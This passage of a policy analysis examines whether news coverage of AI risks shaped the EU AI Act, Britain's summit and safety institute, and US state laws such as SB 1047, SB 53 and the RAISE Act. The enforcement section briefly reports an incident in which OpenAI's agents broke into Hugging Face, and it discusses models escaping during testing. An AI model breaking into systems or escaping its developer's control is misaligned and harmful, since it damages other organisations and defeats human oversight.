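The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread on a large scale. Extinction fits this definition, although the Act never uses the word. A recital also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase appears in the declaration governments signed at the Bletchley summit five weeks before the final deal, so the wording most likely came from diplomacy and the expert advice behind it.

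A provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates this number as

6 × parameters × training tokens

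Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are fragments of text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over it. The threshold is easy to check but only a rough guide to danger, since a better-trained small model can outperform a larger one. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, and a company can argue that its model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

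The Act's general-purpose category may not cover some specialised models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the current rules can't treat ESM3, a model that designs proteins, as general-purpose, even though the Act is meant to reduce the risk of models making bioweapons easier to develop. Legislators designed the category while discussion centred on chatbots, which may be one reason it suits chatbots better than biology tools.

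The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had signed the statement on extinction. Companies that follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside these four.

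An early draft of the code also put large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list. In the final version, companies consider threats to fundamental rights only when they look for risks beyond that list. This ordering is nearly the opposite of the one in the news and much closer to the Delphi experts' ranking.

The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Signing also gives a company less legal protection than following an official technical standard would. The law presumes that a company following such a standard complies, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated guide.

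### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act as part of a package called the digital omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that officials said the package would save businesses €5 billion by 2029. Parliament approved the AI amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

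The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year late. In its recitals, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) attributes the delays to technical standards and national authorities not being ready. The standards were indeed late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, but the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard had come out by October 2026. Without a standard, a company has to work out for itself what a phrase such as "human oversight" requires of its product.

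Missing standards cannot explain every change, however. Companies now have to take measures to help their staff understand AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough, and fewer systems count as safety components. These changes reduce costs, as the lobbying explanation predicts. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), by contrast, criticizes the changes as "more cosmetic than real" and says they mostly gave the EU more time.

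The omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse. The Commission had not proposed this ban. It was added after a scandal in early 2026 over users getting Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Monitor's *EU prepovedala slačenje z umetno inteligenco* (2026), a Slovenian report on the vote, used Grok to explain the ban. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

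The clause on sexual deepfakes is the best example in the Act's history of a clause that followed the news. Yet sexual deepfakes had not been a leading topic overall. In the 27-country count, their category got hardly more coverage than existential risk. A single scandal with identifiable victims seems to have influenced the Act more than years of average coverage.

Legislators may also have had personal reasons to act. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women, about one in six of the women members, and four men to deepfake pornography. The count includes 22 members whose names or portraits appeared beside links to "nudifier" tools, and others for whom only a search result remained. The researchers found manipulated images of eight members online, all women.

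### Enforcement since August 2026

The omnibus did not delay the rules for models with systemic risk, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff a few days before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

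The unit's first big test is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), two weeks before extinction dominated the headlines. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, a Future of Life Institute bulletin).

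It isn't clear whether the Act covers incidents in which models escape from testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. This exemption makes sense for toys or lifts, but an AI model can escape during testing and attack another company's computers.

### Did talk of extinction weaken the Act?

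AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, blames publicity about existential risk for weakening the Act. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who cast doubt on evidence of harm. He argues that AI executives promoted a frightening future so that discrimination and deepfakes would seem minor and only the companies would seem able to control their inventions. The main evidence is a sequence of events. Commission documents from 2021 do not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In 2023 von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning, praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds later and, within a few months, pushed to weaken much of the Act.

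The drafts make the sequence less convincing. Parliament's proposed duties for powerful models became stricter after the pause letter. Von der Leyen asked for the Act's quick adoption in the same speech that Kayser-Bril criticises. The Commission did not formally propose to weaken the law until November 2025, 26 months after the speech.

The 150 companies and three governments that did most to weaken the rules in 2023 warned about competitiveness and wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, not models. Corporate Europe Observatory, which distrusts the industry as much as AlgorithmWatch does, called this focus on uses a Big Tech talking point. Fear of extinction would have undermined their case because it is a reason to regulate models.

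AlgorithmWatch has a stronger case on two points. First, OpenAI's chief executive signed the extinction statement in May 2023, less than a year after the company had lobbied against treating its models as high-risk, so a company can raise public alarm about AI and also resist regulation. Second, after the omnibus, the rules on systemic risk apply while most of those on hiring, credit and other present harms do not, as Kayser-Bril would predict. But legislators gave late standards and compliance costs as their reasons, and the same amendments banned one of the present harms that concern about extinction had supposedly pushed aside.

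AlgorithmWatch's formal position is more moderate. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper for the organisation, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but see weaknesses in the analysis behind extreme positions on AI. This position does not imply that talk of extinction caused the Act's delays.

### The four links in the European case

The first link in the news explanation holds for 2022–24, when existential risk got a small share of news coverage, even in European outlets. There is no comparable count for the years before the 2021 proposal, when officials made the main choice that the explanation has to account for.

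The evidence for the second link, that news coverage shaped the public's ranking, is weaker still. Few Dutch people thought of AI when asked what might cause human extinction, so the public ranking may have resembled the news coverage. But a single poll can't show that Europeans took their ranking from the news. Testing that would require a survey that tracked their ranking of AI dangers through 2023.

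The third link, from voters to politicians, matches the record poorly. Von der Leyen took up the extinction warning when few voters seem to have been thinking about it, and she attributed it to AI developers, academics and experts. The 12 members of Parliament answered the pause letter in 26 days, which left little time for public opinion to change first. Publicity probably influenced these politicians directly rather than through voters.

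The Act took its product-safety structure from existing EU law, its first duties for general-purpose AI predate ChatGPT, and its wording on loss of control came through diplomats and specialists. Publicity in 2023 probably led Parliament to seek stricter duties for powerful models, but that pushed the law towards the danger that news had supposedly caused it to neglect. Only the ban on sexual deepfakes seems to be a response by legislators to a present harm in the headlines.

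## The Bletchley summit and the AI safety institutes

In 2023 the British government took up existential risk from AI, when the topic was a small part of AI news and few voters were thinking about it. Ministers heard about the danger mostly from AI researchers and company heads. They responded with a summit, a testing institute and an international scientific report, but did not pass a law.

### Downing Street and the extinction statement

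On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* noted that Sunak had never publicly acknowledged such a threat before.

Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, among the signatories. The three company heads whom Sunak had just met also signed. The organisers said in an online announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*,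 that they hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme.

Sunak announced the summit in June. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) links the announcement to the statement and describes policymakers at the time as being in "a state of panic". The statement may well have helped Sunak win support for a summit, but it can't have introduced him to the subject.

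Newspapers probably had some influence. The letter calling for a pause in AI development had appeared in March, and Hinton's departure from Google was widely reported at the start of May. In April the technology investor Ian Hogarth had warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like" AI, and two months later Sunak put him in charge of the government's AI taskforce. But if articles like Hogarth's influenced ministers, they did so without first changing public opinion. British polls from that year and the next found that few people thought of AI as a leading cause of extinction. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that low awareness still limited public support for action in 2024.

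### A department with one specialist

The taskforce began as an effort to help Britain adopt "the next generation of safe AI", as ministers told the UK Parliament, with £100 million from the government. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to reflect its work on risk. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

When the taskforce's chair arrived in June, the technology department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave these figures in its first progress report and listed the people it had since brought in, including researchers who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and the Center for AI Safety, which also became an official partner. The government knew so little about the most capable models that it had to get expertise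 from outside, and most people with that expertise worked either for the companies or for groups already worried about catastrophe.

National security officials were the other main influence. They held three of the first seven seats on the taskforce's advisory board, and one of them was the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A former OpenAI researcher, a technology investor, a family doctor and Bengio held the other four. No one on the board came from a trade union, a consumer group or a civil rights organisation.

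### What the countries signed

*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported two weeks before the summit that Sunak wanted other governments to accept the words "catastrophic harm". A week later, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he quoted the extinction statement in full. He called losing control of AI an unlikely and extreme case and told people not to lose sleep over it. But he said leaders had to take it seriously when the developers themselves were warning about it.

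Sunak then ruled out early legislation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. Britain would instead set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, because companies should not be "marking their own homework". Besides fearing disaster, Sunak had an economic motive, as he expected leadership in AI safety to bring jobs and investment to Britain.

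The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) mentions the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but not extinction. It also covers bias, privacy and deceptive content, all of which it describes as critically important. The signatories only "encourage" companies to be open about how they handle dangerous capabilities, and each country can regulate as it likes.

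The Bletchley Declaration may have given people worried about extinction less than they wanted. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter graded the wording "maybe B+" and hoped for agreements "with teeth" later.

### The complaint about a narrow circle

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. Their main complaint, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), was that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI while a few companies tried to shape the rules. The letter, as quoted by UNI Global Union, objected that the meeting was closed to outsiders and focused too much on distant, speculative dangers. Some academics also doubted the focus. Lionel Tarassenko, an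 Oxford engineering professor, said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that extrapolation often gives results no better than random.

The organisers had two replies. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, said the venue was too small for more than 100 guests, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that they had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders beforehand. The size of the venue doesn't explain the choice of guests. The consultation is a better answer, but Sunak had already chosen the summit's subject by then.

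Other critics blame wealthy donors. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023) argues that Silicon Valley money made fringe beliefs respectable in Westminster. A similar dispute broke out in the United States, where the White House adviser David Sacks said public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reports that Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups campaigning for strict rules. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The article also includes a reply that the funding supports nonpartisan work on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits.

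The money probably mattered most by making certain experts available. By the time a department with one specialist looked for help, donors had spent years funding research groups on catastrophic risk. This funding doesn't show that the experts were wrong, and it doesn't easily explain why Hinton and Bengio, who had long and distinguished careers before it began, agreed with them.

Government and the AI companies have become more closely linked since 2023. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* criticises Clifford's 2026 move to the company and points out that Sunak now works there too. The Citizens' *Starmer’s race to AI-fy public services* (2025) raises a similar concern about Jade Leung, who once worked at OpenAI.

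| Name | Role in British policy | Other connection |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Taskforce adviser; leads the international scientific report | Signed the extinction statement |
| Center for AI Safety | Taskforce partner | Organised the extinction statement |
| Paul Christiano | Taskforce adviser | Formerly led a research team at OpenAI |
| Matt Clifford | Summit representative; vice-chair of the taskforce's board | Joined Anthropic in 2026 |
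| Jade Leung | The institute's chief technology officer, then also the prime minister's AI adviser | Formerly at OpenAI |
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister, 2022–24 | Now works for Anthropic |

The job Clifford took in 2026 is not evidence of what he wanted in 2023. Still, officials who might later work for a company have a reason to treat it leniently, and the companies did avoid binding rules. The critics have good evidence that a small group had unusual access, but much less evidence that its members were insincere about the danger.

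### Testing by consent

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and within months it was testing models before companies released them. Its researchers try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and give the company their results. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. The United States announced its own institute during the Bletchley summit, and Japan and several other countries followed. The institutes formed an international network in November 2024.

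Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, compare this work to crash-testing a car. The comparison overstates the institute's power, because a government can keep a car that fails a compulsory test off the road, whereas the institute can test a model only if the company agrees and cannot stop its release. Even so, it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026. But Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) notes that the US government temporarily limited access to some of the latest American models that year, so a company's agreement may not always be enough to secure access.

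The later summits moved away from safety. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily promised to publish safety plans and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its most severe risks within limits they had set themselves. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment and the public benefits of AI. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration, and Britain objected partly because it did too little to address national security. India held an AI Impact Summit a year later.

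Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Sunak had promised that it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, but the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, now said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued its work on loss of control and gave more attention to other present harms, with a new team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse images. A few months later, the American government removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

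The International AI Safety Report has stayed closer to the original purpose. Sunak proposed it on the model of the UN's climate panel, and Bengio led the work. More than 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 governments nominated members of its advisory panel. The first full edition, published in January 2025, made no policy recommendations. It covered fraud, bias and job losses as well as weapons and loss of control, and recorded wide disagreement about how likely loss of control was.

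### Why no law followed

Labour won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models. Eighteen months later a member of the House of Lords complained that there had been neither a consultation nor a draft law, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. In reply, the minister refused to speculate about future legislation (Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). According to the campaign group ControlAI, the government had also promised to give the institute a basis in law.

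Parliament did legislate on a present harm. In May 2026 a minister defending the voluntary approach pointed to the Crime and Policing Act, which lets the government apply rules on illegal content to chatbots that earlier law had missed (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). Experts and company heads could apparently persuade a British government to hold a summit and set up an institute, but not to legislate. The Act fits the news explanation better than the events of 2023 do, since voters and newspapers were paying more attention to harmful chatbots than to extinction.

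There are other possible reasons. Labour wanted AI companies to invest, and Britain depends heavily on American technology. But fear of Washington can't be the whole explanation, because in June 2026 Britain went ahead with a ban on social media for under-16s, which drew a warning from the American embassy. Regulation doesn't always require public pressure either, since the EU imposed duties on general-purpose models with little sign of it.

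### Britain in late 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and immediately abolished the technology department that Sunak had created, though the institute survived. The Spectator's *Burnham's AI shakeup is a shambles* (2026) attacked the abolition. On 8 September, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI but were considering narrower measures.

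In October, after weeks of headlines about extinction, the government proposed a new clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the discretion this would give ministers as very broad. In November, the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went much further. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law, including no legal right to examine a model before release, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a dangerous release.

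On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point. The day before, he had received a letter from the institute's directors, one of whom, Henry de Zoete, had advised Downing Street on AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable models (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

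Burnham said his intervention had come from talks with AI companies, the institute and other leaders, and he credited Sunak with founding the institute (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A prime minister has good reason, though, to credit expert advice rather than headlines. Expert advice reached ministers much as it had in 2023, except that some of the experts now worked inside government. But this time experts were not the only influence. Extinction had been in the news for almost three months, Ritchie cites polls showing up to 89% support for AI regulation, and a cyberattack that Burnham believed AI had assisted had just disrupted the pensions ministry.

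He proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" based on them when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The government has promised another £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting public services. But Parliament had not yet passed the cyber security bill, and the institute still needed the companies' permission to test their models.

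## AI law in the United States

American states have passed hundreds of AI laws since 2023, while Congress has passed almost none. More of the state laws deal with deepfakes than with any other harm, and only California, New York and Illinois require the developers of the most capable models to plan for a catastrophe. News coverage seems to explain this pattern only partly. Existential risk was a small part of AI news until September 2026, which fits the small number of state laws on catastrophe. However, all three states acted before it became major news, and in the weeks afterwards there were many bills and speeches but no federal law.

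### State laws by type of harm

*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) sorts 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 by subject. Hayden wrote it for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life. The table shows the subjects that correspond to a harm. Some laws count in more than one row. The last row comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026), which lists only two laws on frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

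| Subject | State laws, 2023–25 | Share of the 276 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes of all kinds | 82 | 30% |
| Deepfakes in election campaigns | 30 | 11% |
| Sexual deepfakes of adults | 29 | 11% |
| Sexual deepfakes of children | 26 | 9% |
| AI in health care | 25 | 9% |
| High-risk decisions, such as hiring, housing and insurance | 24 | 9% |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4% |
| Data privacy | 5 | 2% |
| Catastrophic risk from frontier models | 2 | 1% |

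Many of the remaining laws fund AI research and teaching or set rules for the government's own use of AI. Only 33 of the 276 laws put specific duties on companies that build or use AI. A typical deepfake law instead punishes the person who makes or spreads the image.

Counts vary by source. In its *2025 State of State AI Policy*, the legislation tracker MultiState counted 144 AI laws for 2025, 67 of them on deepfakes, which is hard to reconcile with Hayden's count of 82 over three years. Researchers at New York University counted 159 AI laws for 2025. But both Hayden's list and MultiState's have deepfakes first and frontier models near the bottom.

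State legislators gave chatbots higher priority in 2026. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July. Fourteen dealt with companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. Republicans controlled eight of the states that passed these chatbot laws, and Democrats controlled six. Most of the chatbot laws require a warning that the chatbot is not human and safeguards against self-harm and sexual content for minors.

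By contrast, states pulled back from laws against discrimination by AI. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law requiring companies to guard against biased AI decisions in areas such as hiring and housing. Legislators postponed it in 2025 and then cut it back sharply. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* notes that broad bills resembling the EU's AI Act had become even rarer by 2026, as states turned to bills that each address a specific harm.

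### Do the laws follow the news?

The harms that the laws address most often differ considerably from those the news covers most. In the 27-country count by Allaham and colleagues, economic harms such as lost jobs appeared in about a quarter of the articles that described a risk, but hardly any state laws before 2026 were meant to prevent them. Sexual deepfakes belonged to a category that appeared in only 8.29% of those articles, yet they account for up to a fifth of the laws. Human-computer interaction, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, got the least coverage of the seven domains in the six-country count and then became the busiest area of state law. The laws and the news match most closely on existential risk, which ranks low in both.

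The article counts stop in October 2024, so chatbots may have had much more coverage by the time legislators turned to them. Hayden attributes some of the pressure to lawsuits over the suicides of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who had confided in chatbots. These cases may have moved legislators much as the Grok scandal did in Europe.

States are more likely to legislate on an AI risk when the legal remedy is simple. A state that already bans images of child abuse can cover AI-made ones by adding a few words to the statute, but no such small change can deal with unemployment or the loss of control over AI.

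Even a perfect match between laws and news coverage would not prove that legislators took their priorities from newspapers. The same event can prompt both a story and a bill. If pupils circulate fake nude pictures of a classmate, for example, the parents might call both a reporter and their state senator. Reporters also cover bills, so a bill can be the cause of the coverage. A match would be stronger evidence if coverage rose before the bills appeared, and if equally serious harms that got less coverage also got fewer laws.

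Counting laws also exaggerates the neglect of catastrophic risk. Each state has to write its own criminal law on deepfakes, so covering the whole country may take 50 laws. But a catastrophic-risk law in a single large state can influence how a company develops a model that it sells everywhere.

### What local officials expected

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from counties, cities and townships, one of 524 officials in spring 2022 and one of 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and it rose more among Republicans (43% to 68%) than among Democrats (75% to 84%). The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

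The second survey coincided with Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and the statement on extinction, so the surveys are some of the best evidence that publicity about AI affects politicians. But many officials had probably tried ChatGPT by then, and the researchers could not rule out other influences.

The survey shows more clearly that officials wanted regulation than which dangers they wanted it to address. By 2050, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 59% more political polarisation. Stricter data privacy rules were supported by 80%, rules to make AI "safe, robust, and fair" by 72%, and checks for bias in hiring systems by 52%. Someone could support the "safe, robust, and fair" rules out of concern about either biased software or human extinction.

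Local officials' fears do not match the state laws well either. Surveillance ranked first among their fears, but Hayden found only seven laws on facial recognition and other police uses of AI. However, local officials do not write state laws, and 57% thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democrat in the California senate, introduced SB 1047, the first major state bill on catastrophic AI risk. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction. The bill would have made developers of the largest models write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The table compares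 the bill with the laws that followed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as first passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models or companies covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Much the same as SB 53 |
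| Level of harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Could the law forbid a release? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
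| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the EU's. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with a trillion parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

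Legislators weakened SB 1047 in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request. They dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to it. They also limited the attorney general's power to sue a company before its model had caused harm. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

AI scientists were also divided, so the legislature could not simply follow the experts. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, who are equally well known, thought it would damage research and open-source software.

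The polls were also hard to interpret. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that between 59% and 70% of Californians supported the bill. The state's chamber of commerce found 28% in favour and 46% against, after telling people that the bill would create a new regulator and could cost small startups tens of millions of dollars in fines. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so each poll largely measured how people reacted to its description of the bill.

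Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He said that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether people used a model for anything risky. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

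News coverage does not explain this case well. A state legislature passed strict rules on catastrophic risk when such risks got little coverage and few voters considered them a priority. The bill failed because the governor vetoed it after heavy industry lobbying.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other scholars to lead a group on frontier AI policy. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended more openness from developers, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and some outside checks. Wiener had already introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, which he expanded to follow much of this advice. Before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Several technology trade groups opposed it, and OpenAI urged Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead.

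Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The law's main duty, described in MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), is to write, publish and follow a plan that explains how the company uses national and international standards. Companies must also send the state's emergency office summaries of any catastrophic risks they find when using their models internally. The law counts a model's escape from its developer's control as one possible cause of catastrophe.

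Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't fully explain why he accepted SB 53. He had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and limited its main duties to large companies. SB 53 differed in what it required of companies, dropping the audits, the duty to be able to shut a model down and the ban on dangerous releases.

This is close to what the lobbying explanation predicts, because only the cheap duties survived. Most of the leading developers had already promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety plans. California's penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum of 3% of yearly revenue would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Still, SB 53 turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty, and the state can now sue a company that breaks its own published plan.

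New York's law was weakened in a similar way. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Hinton and Bengio supported it, and its advocates cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers favoured it. Technology trade groups and investors opposed it. A political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later announced it would campaign against the bill's author, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress.

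Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amended text replaced the ban with publication requirements modelled on California's and cut the top penalty by 90%. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created a state office to oversee developers. Hochul said a common standard was needed while the federal government lagged behind. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage*.

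Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues write in *State Technology Policy Report 2025* that the Trump administration's push to stop states from enforcing AI laws appears to have kick-started the RAISE Act and similar efforts. The push can't have started the RAISE Act, which Bores introduced in March 2025, two months before House Republicans proposed such a ban, but it may well have helped the bill pass in June.

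Illinois restored some of what California had removed. Its legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and to have yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). Pritzker blamed "special interests" for the lack of a federal law (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

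OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, although it had opposed earlier ones. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that the company likened such laws to federalism in reverse, with a few large states in effect writing the national rules. A company already subject to two similar laws may gain more from a third that matches them than from continuing to resist. Lobbying therefore does not always weaken a law, though the audits in the Illinois bill do not begin until 2028.

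### Federal policy before September 2026

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The legal basis for these requirements was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute. The threshold was the same as in the state laws, but it was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. The order also directed agencies to address discrimination, privacy, fraud and the effects of AI on workers.

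A *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI was one influence on the order. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the film had given the president more to worry about. Reed said Biden had also seen fake AI images of himself and heard a cloned voice. His account is better evidence that vivid examples can affect a leader than it is evidence that newspapers do.

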